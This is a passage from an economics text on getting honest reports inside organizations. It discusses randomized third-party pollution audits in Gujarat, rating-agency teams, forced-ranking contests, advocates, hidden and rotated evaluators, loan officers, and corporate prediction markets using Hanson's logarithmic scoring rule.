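The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the new system depend on one another:

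| Change | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants would hire auditors known to be lenient |
| A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant | Auditors would compete on price and skip the measurements |
| Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of readings | Auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings, or sell a clean report |
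| From the second year, pay depended on accuracy | A bad result in a back-check would have no definite cost |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places without warning, typically ten days after the auditor. They never audited plants of this kind, so they weren't competing for the auditors' work. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Like the boss in Prendergast's model of yes-men, the scheme's designers paid people for agreeing with somebody else's estimate, but the auditors could not copy the college's reading because the college had not yet taken it.

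To measure honesty in both groups, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system in the last season of 2010. The auditors of those plants didn't know this could happen.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. About 73% of their readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges' back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the plant to be within the limit. The back-checks showed no bunching just under the limit, so plants can't have been aiming for that result and achieving it. Some of the invented readings were higher than the plant's true emissions, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit saved auditors the cost of measuring a very clean plant.

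Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. On average, auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the colleges found, and the new system narrowed this gap by 0.21 standard deviations. Some false reporting continued. For particulates, 39% of readings by auditors under the new system were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

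Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a pollutant as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore depended on the terms on which a firm was working, not on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This pattern fits how the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than 50%. A few extremely dirty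 plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest 0.5% or 1% of readings. They think those readings are genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

A parallel experiment suggests that more frequent inspections are not enough to reduce pollution. Retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections at some plants, raising the number from roughly two to four a year. According to the preliminary analysis in the team's report to its funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), these plants received more citations but did not cut their pollution significantly.

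The parts of the new system were introduced together, and the sample was too small for the researchers to test each one separately. The higher fee alone probably did little. They estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average price, so an auditor would typically have earned more by continuing to invent readings. The accuracy pay seems to have helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from other plants stayed level. But this before-and-after comparison would mislead if something else changed for the treated plants at the same time. Back-checks may also work by themselves, since auditors at old-system plants reported more accurately if a college had recently checked another of their clients.

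It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to the product launch, because these were outside auditors reporting to a government regulator, not a firm's own staff. They also measured something physical, so a college could repeat a reading with the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. A firm could not re-measure a 20% chance that way. It could only back-check the facts behind the estimate, such as how many serious faults are still open and whether a supplier has confirmed its delivery date. Colleagues also have more ways to do each other favours than an auditor and a textile plant matched by lottery. Finally, the plants in Gujarat had good reason to care about an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study.

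The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. Their study lasted two years, and they warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Two teams in one rating agency

*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides evidence from inside one of the three largest rating agencies. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of debts that a bank sells to investors in slices, with the safest slice paid first. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, rating agencies gave many of these slices their top grade, AAA. At the agency studied, the ratings team set the grade and also had to keep the banks happy. A separate surveillance team, which did not have to win business, then monitored the CDO.

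Both teams used the same computer model of default risk, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean. Each had to supply the model with two main assumptions, one about the credit quality of the debts and one about how likely they were to default together. Griffin and Tang studied the 355 CDOs issued from 2002 to 2007 for which the surveillance team had reported within 180 days of the rating.

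| | Surveillance team more pessimistic | Surveillance team more optimistic | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to default together | 58.6% of CDOs | 38.9% | 15% higher |
| Quality of the debts | 36.8% | 9.9% | one third of a rating notch lower |

Griffin and Tang found that the surveillance team had been more accurate. The further the ratings team's correlation assumption lay below the surveillance team's, the more the agency later downgraded the AAA slices. The effect was usually modest. A gap of one full unit on the agency's scale doubled the odds of a worse downgrade, but the average gap of 0.116 raised them by only about 9%. Differences over the quality of the debts did not predict downgrades.

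The comparison is imperfect because the work was not assigned at random and the surveillance team reported later. Griffin and Tang tested whether changes in the pools or a turn in the housing market between the two reports explained the gap, and found that neither did. The surveillance team did not have better resources either; the ratings analysts were commonly thought to have higher pay and more staff. The most plausible remaining explanation is that the two teams had different stakes.

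The agency seems to have made little use of the better reports. Using the surveillance team's figures, Griffin and Tang estimate that about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for that rating. A firm can keep its reviewers independent and still leave the decision to people who don't want to hear from them.

### Fixing the prizes in advance

A reviewer may be lenient out of fondness for the people under review, even without a side deal. The firm could try to correct for this by paying the reviewer more for harsher verdicts, but Letina, Liu and Netzer (2020) point out in *Delegating performance evaluation* that most people would regard such payments as a conflict of interest, and that they are sometimes illegal. The paper looks for the best scheme without such payments. In its model, the reviewer sees how hard each employee has worked and cares about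 both the firm's profits and the employees' welfare, but the firm doesn't know how much weight the reviewer gives to each.

If the total bonus depends on the reviewer's report, a kind reviewer will report whatever gets the employees the most money, and a reviewer devoted to the firm will report whatever gets them the least, regardless of how anyone has worked. The firm therefore has to fix the total in advance. It also has to fix how unequal the bonuses are, because a kind reviewer who could divide the money freely would give everyone the same amount. The result is a contest in which the firm sets the prizes and the reviewer decides only who gets which.

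For *n* employees who dislike risk, the best prizes are *n* − 1 equal ones and one of zero. With five employees and a pool of $10,000, for example, four get $2,500 each and one gets nothing. If all five work as hard as the firm asks, the reviewer picks at random who gets nothing, so each can expect $2,000 on average. Anyone who does less than the others is sure to get nothing.

The lottery wastes some money, because people who dislike risk value a gamble at less than its average. If the employees' utility from a sum of money is its square root, the 80% chance of $2,500 is worth only as much to each as a certain $1,600. The waste shrinks as the group grows. Letina and colleagues give a formula for two employees, which can be extended to larger groups. With the same square-root preferences and a disutility of effort that rises with the square of effort, the firm makes 79% of the profit it could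 make by observing the work directly if it has two employees, and 97% if it has ten.

Managers complain that forced rankings, the system General Electric made famous, require them to mark somebody down even in an excellent team. In the model this is unavoidable, because managers who were allowed to reward everybody would do so even when nobody deserved it.

Letina and colleagues assume a reviewer who likes all the employees equally. A reviewer with favourites will give them the prizes unless the firm can hide who did which work. Employees may also sabotage one another or agree to work less hard, as workers on a large British farm did under relative pay. A reviewer who does not care who loses has no reason to lie, but also no reason to be careful. If employees expect the loser to be chosen without regard to their work, none of them will make an effort.

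Fixed prizes also give the director less information. Suppose a reviewer likes five project teams and has to estimate each project's chance of shipping on time. All five estimates will be too high. If the director asks only which project is most likely to slip, the reviewer can't favor every team and may as well answer honestly. But then the director won't know whether one project is in trouble or all of them are.

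### Opposed advocates

A firm can also pay different people to argue for different decisions, instead of hiring one impartial investigator. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) showed in *Advocates* that this can cost less.

Suppose the director has to decide whether to expand a product, cancel it or leave it unchanged. There may be good evidence for expanding and good evidence for cancelling. Searching for either kind takes work that the searcher would not do for less than $1,000, and each search succeeds 30% of the time. If only one kind turns up, the director acts on it. If he gets both or neither, he changes nothing. He can't see how hard anyone has searched, so he can base pay only on the decision, and he can't fine anybody.

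A neutral investigator needs a bonus for any decision other than "no change", or there would be no reason to search. One search produces such a decision 30% of the time. Doing both searches raises this only to 42%, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. The extra 12 points have to cover the $1,000 cost of the second search, so the bonus must be at least $8,333, and the investigator earns $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If the firm hires two advocates, each earns a bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of $4,762 is then enough, and the firm pays the two advocates a total of $2,000 on average.

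If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus could persuade the neutral investigator to do both, because the second search would be at least as likely to spoil a finding as to produce one. An advocate never has this problem, since evidence for their own side always helps them.

Later work mostly supports the idea. *Partisan Advocates* finds that people who prefer one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, and also considers pay that depends on the information an advocate provides. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also theoretical, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties, and favours the two parties even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. In the laboratory test in *Information Gatekeepers*, opposed players gathered evidence much as theory predicts, but about 15% of their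 choices were mistakes, more often gathering too much than too little.

In the same experiment, players gathered more evidence when it cost them little and their opponent a lot. This suggests a problem for the product launch. The lead already argues for her own project and can easily get evidence about it, while a colleague from another division who is paid to argue for a delay has to dig for it. The lead can keep quiet about the slipping supplier and hope that nobody finds out. Letting the colleague question her may not help, since Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* shows, in a model of court cases, that cross-examination without proper safeguards makes decisions worse. Two advocates whose pay depends on the decision also have no reason to tell the director that the chance is 20%. One will argue that the project is on track and the other that it isn't, so he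 has to work out the number himself.

### What independence costs

Whether the director should rely on an outsider or the lead depends on how little the outsider knows and how biased the lead is. In the earlier cheap talk model, the director's typical error was 25 points when the lead's bias was 0.2 and 18 points when it was 0.1. If a tester from another division gives honest estimates that are typically 20 points off, and the director can use only one source, he should prefer the tester to the more biased lead but not to the less biased one. An independent reviewer is therefore most useful where people's careers depend heavily on the report and an outsider can learn the facts quickly. Pollution readings meet both conditions, but the prospects of half-finished software probably meet only the first.

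Independent evaluators may also do very little. A flat fee removes the reason to lie, but it pays the same for an hour's work as for a day's. The lead doesn't need to corrupt the findings if she can persuade the reviewer not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model by letting the agent pay the supervisor to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring tends to produce information with little effort. When it takes more, the firm has to pay for effort as well as honesty, and it can't tell a reviewer who found nothing from one who never looked. Back-checks help with both problems, since an invented reading is as likely to be wrong as a dishonest one.

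Finally, somebody still has to choose and pay the evaluator. In Gujarat this was done by the researchers, who had no stake in how clean any plant appeared. In a firm, it may be done by a central quality office whose head reports to the director. If the director has already promised customers the launch date, the reviewer has a reason to please him instead of the lead. The firm would do better to have the reviewer answer to someone who loses nothing when a launch slips, though a small firm may have no such person.

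Evaluators are also harder to keep independent when they need time to learn the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor should perhaps stay for more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, as in financial auditing. But Tirole argues that long relationships make hidden deals easier to keep, and sees this as one reason firms hire consultants and governments rotate civil servants.

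## Evaluators who are rotated or not known in advance

A firm with no suitable outsider can still weaken the relationship between the lead and the person who evaluates her. If several managers know her work, the firm can keep secret which of them will evaluate her, so she gains less by courting any one of them. It can also move the evaluator to another post after a fixed time, so that a successor reviews the same project and may find what the previous evaluator left out.

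### Hiding who will evaluate

Suppose the director and a colleague both see the lead's work, and one of them will rate her at the end of the year. An hour spent on either man's favourite feature raises his rating of her by one point and leaves the other's unchanged. An hour of ordinary work, such as fixing faults, raises both men's ratings by 0.7. If she knows that the director will rate her, she works on his feature. If each man is equally likely to rate her, an hour on either feature raises her expected rating by only 0.5, so she fixes faults instead. But if ordinary work raised the ratings by only 0.4, she would still work on favourite features, with no reason to prefer the director's to his colleague's.

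De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, built a model along these lines and tested it on 3,785 junior civil servants in 788 Chinese townships. The civil servants were college graduates working as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Each graduate reports to both a party leader and an administrative leader, but only one of them evaluates her, and his opinion strongly affects whether she gets a permanent post. She may therefore put his assignments ahead of the other leader's, or do him personal favors such as making his tea and collecting his children from school.

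For the evaluation year that began in September 2017, the researchers used a lottery to choose which leader would evaluate each graduate. They told two thirds of the graduates the result at the start, as the government normally would. The other third learned only that each leader had an even chance and that the draw would take place at the end of the year. The researchers did not tell the leaders of either group which of them had been chosen.

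Employees rarely admit to flattering a boss, so de Janvry and colleagues inferred flattery from the ratings. They asked both leaders to score each graduate from 1 to 7, although only the score from the evaluator, whom a lottery had picked, would count. Because the choice was random, the two scores should have been the same on average unless the graduates treated the two leaders differently.

When graduates knew which leader was their evaluator, he scored them about 0.16 points higher than the other leader did. The researchers' estimate is 0.31 points, which counts this advantage twice. It measures how much the gap between the two leaders' scores shifts when the evaluator is one leader instead of the other. Among graduates who didn't know, the researchers found no significant difference. Colleagues seem to have noticed the difference too. In an earlier summary, *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic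 performance* (2022), the researchers report that colleagues who had to guess which leader would be more positive picked the evaluator 57% of the time when the graduate knew who he was.

About a third of the evaluators whose graduates knew their identity found out about their role before scoring, which might have made them more generous. But the gap was almost the same size among those who hadn't found out. Graduates who knew their evaluator also reported doing more of his assignments, and improved more in the parts of the job he cared about.

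Graduates from the same county as their evaluator scored 0.19 points higher than other graduates when they knew who the evaluator was, but there was no detectable difference when they didn't. The evaluator knew where they came from in both cases, so the favouritism seems to have needed some effort from the graduates.

Hiding the evaluator also improved the graduates' work:

| Measure | Average | Change when the evaluator was hidden |
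|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' score (1–7) | 5.23 | +0.22 |
| Share of colleagues ranking her in the top 10% | 71% | +8 points |
| Score from the leader whose opinion didn't count | 5.11 | +0.22 |
| Score from the evaluator | 5.19 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Monthly pay | 2,104 yuan | +49 yuan |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | 1,852 yuan | +116 yuan (borderline) |

Colleagues answered anonymously and had no say in promotions. They placed 71% of people in the top tenth, so the level of their scores means little, but the difference between the two groups is still informative. The pay figures are stronger evidence because bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime. The nurses' increase equals the pay for almost six extra night shifts a month, though the estimate is based on only 193 nurses. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their leaders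 changed posts, but dropout rates were similar in both groups.

An extra point from the evaluator raised a graduate's chance of a permanent post by about 7 percentage points, while an extra point from the other leader made no significant difference. Hiding the evaluators' identity barely changed their scores, so it barely changed promotion rates either. The graduates did better work, but the experiment doesn't show that the government got better information about them.

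In the launch forecast, hiding the evaluator removes the lead's reason to please one particular manager, but she still has reason to say what all the managers want to hear. If both the director and his colleague want to hear that the project is on track, she will say so whoever rates her. Even if they disagree, she may not report what she believes. Suppose she believes 20% but knows that one of them believes 70% and the other 30%. If each is equally likely to rate her, and her rating falls with the square of the distance between her answer and the evaluator's, her best answer is 50%.

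The method also needs at least two managers who know the work about equally well. De Janvry and colleagues point out that hiding the evaluator might not help if one supervisor is clearly the better judge and the organization can identify him and commit to using him. In a firm where only the director follows the project closely, hiding the evaluator means that half the evaluations come from someone who hardly knows what the lead did.

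### Trouble that a successor would find

A bank's loan officer is in much the same position as the lead. She recommends how much to lend to a company and then reports on whether the company will repay, so a bad report casts doubt on her earlier judgement. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008; journal version 2010), Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied 100 such officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies at the Argentine arm of a multinational bank. Every month the officers rated each company from 1, the safest, to 3. Ratings of 4 and 5 were for companies already in default or foreclosure.

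The bank recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years. Fewer than 5% of officer-company pairings ended in any given month of their first two and a half years. Of those that reached month 34, 58% ended within the next three months.

The bank often handed companies in default to a specialist, so simply comparing officers who moved with officers who stayed would confuse the effects of rotation with the effects of a company's financial trouble. The three-year date avoids this because it depends only on when the officer took on the company. Hertzberg and colleagues also used Argentina's public credit registry to compare each rating with those other banks gave the same company in the same month. If a company's finances had worsened, the other banks' ratings should have changed too.

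The measure of the ratings' usefulness was how much more likely a company rated 2 was to default within a year than one rated 1, after accounting for other banks' opinions of the companies. The difference was 20 percentage points at the end of an officer's first year with a company and zero at the end of the second, by which time the ratings had become too optimistic. As the three-year rotation date approached, officers downgraded more companies, and the difference rose to 28 points.

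Officers who kept their companies improved their ratings before the date as much as those who moved, so the prospect of rotation was enough to improve ratings. The bank also had a computer program that rated companies from their accounts, collateral and payment history. Its ratings did not follow the same pattern, which suggests that officers had been collecting information all along and withholding some of it.

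Officers had good reason to downgrade a company themselves before the rotation date. Those who did so in the six months before it later managed about 14% fewer companies, while those whose successor made the downgrade later managed about 28% fewer. These estimates control for how risky the officers' other companies were. Without those controls, the figures are 10% and 37%.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which good officers both make sounder loans and notice trouble more often. Suppose that half of officers are good, and that 70% of a good officer's companies are healthy, compared with 30% of a poor officer's. When a company is in trouble, a good officer notices 65% of the time and a poor one 35%. If an officer admits that a company is in trouble, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is good falls from 50% to 44%, because the bad loan counts against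 her slightly more than spotting it counts in her favour. If nobody else will look, silence leaves the estimate at about 50%, so she keeps quiet.

Now suppose a successor will take over and has an even chance of noticing the trouble. If the first officer stays silent and the successor reports it, the bank concludes that she made a bad loan and also missed the problem, and its estimate falls to 19%. If the successor misses it too, the estimate is 59%. Staying silent therefore gives her an average estimate of 39%, which is lower than the 44% she gets by confessing.

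This works only if successors are willing to report what they find. Successors at the Argentine bank were willing to, since a downgrade in an officer's first six months with a company had no significant effect on her career. These downgrades were still only about a tenth as common as downgrades in the six months before the rotation date, presumably because the previous officers had already reported most of the bad news.

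This bank gave officers fewer companies after they reported trouble midway. That is evidence against another explanation, based on Tirole's argument that long relationships make hidden deals easier, that rotation simply ends a friendship between officer and borrower. If that were the reason, the bank should have welcomed a midway report of trouble as a sign that the officer hadn't made a deal.

The bank also used the better ratings. In the year before the date, its lending responded more to downgrades, and it lent more overall relative to other banks, as one would expect if it could now tell good borrowers from bad ones. It still put up with less accurate ratings in the middle of each pairing, probably because moving officers more often would lose too much of their knowledge of the companies.

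### When nobody can tell who was at fault

An Indian bank with nearly the same rule had the opposite experience. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied 43,771 crop loans that 44 officers made in 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. The bank moved its officers after about three years. Each loan was due in a single payment after exactly one year, so an officer who made a loan after about two years in the branch could expect a successor to collect it.

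Farmers were 10 percentage points more likely to miss the due date on loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term than on earlier loans, and 22 points more likely on loans made in the last month. Loans that an officer made in the week before leaving were 39 points more likely to default than loans the successor made in the following week. Default was common overall. Farmers didn't fully repay 63% of all loans by the due date, though only 27% stayed unpaid long enough for the bank to class them as bad.

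Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference from Argentina to the kind of information officers used. Hard information, such as a company's accounts, can be hidden, but others can check it once someone finds it. Soft information is a judgement that others can't check, such as whether a farmer is honest or has relatives who would help after a bad harvest. Officers had to rely mostly on soft information because these farmers kept no accounts, filed no tax returns and had no public credit history. If a farmer defaulted, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the second had failed to keep in touch.

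An example shows how this weakens the incentive to work. Suppose that checking on a farmer takes work an officer would not do for less than $100, and that it cuts the chance of default by 20 percentage points. If she alone handles the loan and would lose $600 in career prospects from a default, the work saves her $120 on average, so she does it. If the bank splits the blame evenly between two officers, the work saves her only $60, so she doesn't. The bank could blame both officers in full, but each would then answer for the other's mistakes, and nobody would want to take over a colleague's loans.

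Two results support this account. Some officers stayed longer than planned and collected loans that they had expected to hand over. The default rate on these loans was at least 15 percentage points higher than on the same officers' earlier ones, although no successor was involved and nothing had disturbed the officer's relationship with the farmer. The officers seem to have taken less care with these loans because they expected to leave before collecting them.

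The bank's only hard information about a farmer was whether he had repaid earlier loans, and officers who were about to leave were less likely to lend to farmers who hadn't. Among repeat borrowers, past default was 11.4% less common for loans that passed to a successor than for other loans. The portfolios these officers handed over looked better in the bank's records, but the loans that passed to a successor were still much more likely to default than the rest.

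Bhowal and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weaker that incoming officers also neglected the loans they inherited. But those officers did treat the inherited farmers with suspicion. Farmers who had repaid a loan from the previous officer waited 33 to 40 days longer than other farmers for their next loan.

### When rotation helps

The two banks differed in several ways that could affect the results:

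| | Argentine bank | Indian bank |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Small and medium-sized companies | Farmers with under two hectares |
| What a successor could check | Accounts, collateral, payment record | Little except past repayment |
| Signs of trouble during the loan | Missed interest payments | None, since the only payment came at the end |
| What advanced an officer's career | The bank's view of her ability | Mainly years of service |
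| As rotation approached | Ratings became more accurate | New loans became likelier to default |

Rotation is more likely to help when the successor can prove what she finds, and when the results of the work appear before the evaluator leaves. Officers' career incentives may also matter. Indian officers who advanced mainly by years of service may have had little to lose from a bad loan, whoever got the blame. In Argentina, the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were already settled, didn't change their ratings as rotation approached. But fear of exposure did affect Indian officers' choices when a default was on record, so a lack of career incentives can't be the whole explanation.

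Hertzberg and colleagues measured how accurately officers reported on loans they had already made, while Bhowal and colleagues measured how carefully officers chose new borrowers. Hertzberg and colleagues found no change in the companies' actual chance of default as rotation approached. A single rotation rule could improve reports on old projects and still lead people to neglect new ones.

Rotation also has costs unrelated to blame. Drexler and Schoar (2011), in *Does Soft Information Matters?*, found that when a loan officer was unexpectedly absent because of illness, pregnancy, dismissal or retirement, the officer's existing clients became 15% more likely to miss a payment, and more likely to borrow from another bank. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that Brazilian banks with higher staff turnover between 2003 and 2019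 were less profitable and had thinner buffers against losses, particularly when the people leaving were loan officers. The losses from planned rotation should be smaller, because a rotated officer is still at the bank to answer questions.

Information may pass poorly between parts of a firm even when nobody leaves. In *Information frictions inside a bank*, Gong, Ongena and colleagues (2025) found that companies that switched branches within one Chinese bank paid lower interest margins on their new loans, but the margins returned to market level within a year and later rose above it. They link this pattern to theories of imperfect information flow within firms.

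In the product launch, the list of open faults and the supplier's e-mails are hard information, and the 20% estimate is soft. Suppose the firm rotates its project reviewers, and one leaves behind an estimate of 60% when the honest figure is 20%. If the launch slips, the successor can't prove that the estimate was dishonest, because projects with a real 60% chance of launching on time also slip four times in ten. But if the first reviewer also had to record the facts that a back-check would cover, the successor can show that any false entry was false when it was made.

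The firm could also ask the incoming reviewer for her own estimate in the first weeks, before anyone holds her responsible for the project. She would have a reason to make it too low, since she could then get credit for any later improvement. New officers at the Argentine bank could have been tempted in the same way, but their ratings predicted default as well as those of the officers they replaced. Hertzberg and colleagues assume that officers needed evidence to downgrade a company, and a firm that rotates reviewers should probably ask them for evidence too.

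Written facts can be manipulated too. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* describes loans that depended on hard information alone, made by officers paid by the volume they lent. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers increasingly tried again until it passed, and loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. A reviewer paid for each project that goes ahead could manipulate a list of faults in the same way.

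The firm also has to decide how much to tell reviewers about when they will move. Argentine officers who stayed had behaved as well as those who left, so Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could avoid the cost of moving everyone by rotating only some officers, chosen at random. Officers would still know the date on which they might move. In India, knowing the date seems to have let officers plan to do less. Among loans that passed from one officer to another, the default rate was at least 17 percentage points higher for those made by officers who moved on schedule than for those made by officers the bank moved early, though the bank's reasons for the early moves are unclear.

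A completely unpredictable date would weaken the threat that worked in Argentina. If officers moved at random times, after three years on average, each would have about a one in six chance of moving within the next six months. Under the actual rule, an officer who had been with a company for thirty months had at least a 58% chance. A known date with a lottery therefore suits reviewers whose work leaves records that a successor can check. For reviewers who rely on judgement and whose mistakes come to light only after they leave, an unpredictable date or a term long enough to see the launch through is probably safer.

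## How an internal prediction market works

In the arrangements described so far, the firm decides whom to ask. An engineer who knows that a supplier is falling behind schedule, or a tester who knows how many faults are still open, can help the director only if someone consults them. An internal prediction market lets them share what they know without being asked. Only people in the firm can take part, and they trade contracts that pay out according to a future event, such as whether the product ships on time. The price of a contract serves as a forecast, and people who move it in the right direction make a profit.

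*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes three of the largest internal prediction markets, at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a maker of fuels, chemicals and building materials. The final version (2015) anonymizes Koch as "Firm X".

### From question to payout

The organizer first writes a question that events will settle, such as "Will customers be able to buy the product by 30 June?" rather than "Is the project going well?" This was easier at Google because its quarterly objectives already had to contain a number, such as a launch month or a count of users. Google's markets covered more than 60% of the company-wide objectives, leaving out some projects that were too confidential for a market any employee could join. Ford wanted to know which new car features customers would like. Waiting for sales would have taken too long, so it asked whether each feature,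 such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a review by the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists the difficulty of writing good, informative questions among the likely reasons why such markets have not become common.

The organizer then issues securities, which are contracts that pay according to the answer. The three firms used four kinds:

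| Kind | Example | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will the president win re-election? (Koch) | 1 unit if yes |
| Ranges | How many people will use Gmail at the end of the quarter? (Google) | 1 unit for the range that contains the answer |
| Over or under | Will a price or economic figure exceed an expert's middle estimate? (Koch) | 1 unit if it does |
| Linear | How many cars of one model will Ford sell in a week? | An amount proportional to sales |

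Google usually asked an expert, such as the product's manager, to divide the possible outcomes into five ranges that looked equally likely. The choice of ranges matters because some people treat them as a hint and lean towards giving each the same probability.

Traders also need a currency to trade with. Google gave each trader the same amount of an artificial currency at the start of every quarter, so a project lead started with no more than a tester.

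Suppose the launch market offers two securities at 0.50 each. One pays 1 unit if the product ships on time, and the other pays 1 unit if it is late. The tester thinks the chance of a delay is 80%, so the "late" security is worth 0.80 to her and she buys it. Her buying pushes the price up. When it reaches 0.80, she has no reason to buy more, and the director can read the price as an 80% chance of a delay. Other employees also see the price and trade if they disagree with it. After the launch date, the organizer pays 1 unit for each winning security and nothing for the others.

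Google displayed the prices from its prediction market on the front page of its internal website. At a company meeting, a senior executive noted that traders had been betting heavily against an objective the firm had missed for six quarters in a row, and joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management changed its plans, and the firm met the objective that quarter.

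The market draws on people who have no stake in the project. At Google, members of the team in question and their friends made only about 10% of the trades. The firm doesn't have to find an impartial reviewer, since people who believe the price is wrong choose to trade. They earn money only by improving on the price, so they gain nothing by repeating the common opinion. This removes the main problem with the boss in Prendergast's model, who pays employees for agreeing with him.

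Firms differ in how many people they let trade. Ford admitted staff from marketing, engineering and design. Koch hand-picked 58 people, and the 57 who took part made an average of 220 trades each, compared with 48 at Google and 10 at Ford.

### Trading with colleagues or with a program

Google's employees traded with one another in a continuous double auction. Buyers post the prices they would pay, sellers post the prices they would accept, and a trade takes place whenever the two meet. The organizer issues securities in complete sets. Anyone can exchange 1 unit of currency for one "on time" and one "late" security, or hand in a set and get the unit back. The tester could buy a set for 1 unit and sell "on time" to a colleague for 0.40, so she would hold "late" at a net cost of 0.60. If colleagues were bidding 0.45 for "on time" and 0.60 for "late", she could buy a set, sell both securities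 and make 0.05 without risk. Google's traders did this, which kept the prices consistent with each other.

The organizer cannot lose currency in such an auction, because every set pays out exactly what someone paid for it. But the tester needs a colleague who will trade with her. If nobody will buy "on time" at 0.40 or sell "late" at 0.60, the director sees only an unfilled offer.

Ford and Koch used software from Inkling Markets, in which employees traded with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. According to *Inkling*, the company's account of its own experience, the market maker also allowed an interface simple enough for employees at every level.

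The drawback is that someone has to choose the first price. Google advised teams to set objectives that they would meet 65% of the time. If a program opened the market on every deadline at 50%, whoever traded first could profit easily by buying "on time". Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that this can be counterproductive when people trade for bragging rights, since the top places would go to the fastest traders. With few traders, the price may also stay too close to where it started.

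### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Inkling's program used a formula by Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule or LMSR. The program counts how many of each security it has sold. Call these numbers *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. It then calculates

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln Σ exp(*qᵢ*/*b*),

where *b* sets the scale of payments, much as it did in the quadratic scoring rule. A trader pays the difference between *C* after her purchase and *C* before it. The price of a very small amount of security *i* is

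*pᵢ* = exp(*qᵢ*/*b*) / Σ exp(*qⱼ*/*b*),

so the prices always add up to 1.

Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so both prices are 0.50. To move "late" to 0.80, the tester needs exp(*q*/100) to equal 4, which means buying 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 securities. They cost her 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2 = 91.6 units, or about 0.66 each, because the price rises as she buys. If the product is late, she collects 138.6 and gains 47.0. If it ships on time, she loses 91.6. Since she puts the chance of a delay at 80%, she expects to gain 19.3 on average. She would expect less if she stopped at any other price:

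| Price of "late" when she stops | Securities bought | Cost | Gain if late | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.80 | 138.6 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.90 | 219.7 | 160.9 | 58.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.99 | 459.5 | 391.2 | 68.3 | −23.6 |

A trader expects to earn the most by reporting her honest probability, because her profit follows a logarithmic scoring rule. Her profit or loss is 100 × ln(new probability / old probability), using the probabilities of the outcome that occurred. If she raises the probability of a delay from 0.5 to 0.8, her result is 100 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 47.0 for a delay and 100 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −91.6 for an on-time launch. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the rule as a forecast that anyone may replace by paying the previous forecaster's score and receiving the score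 for their own forecast.

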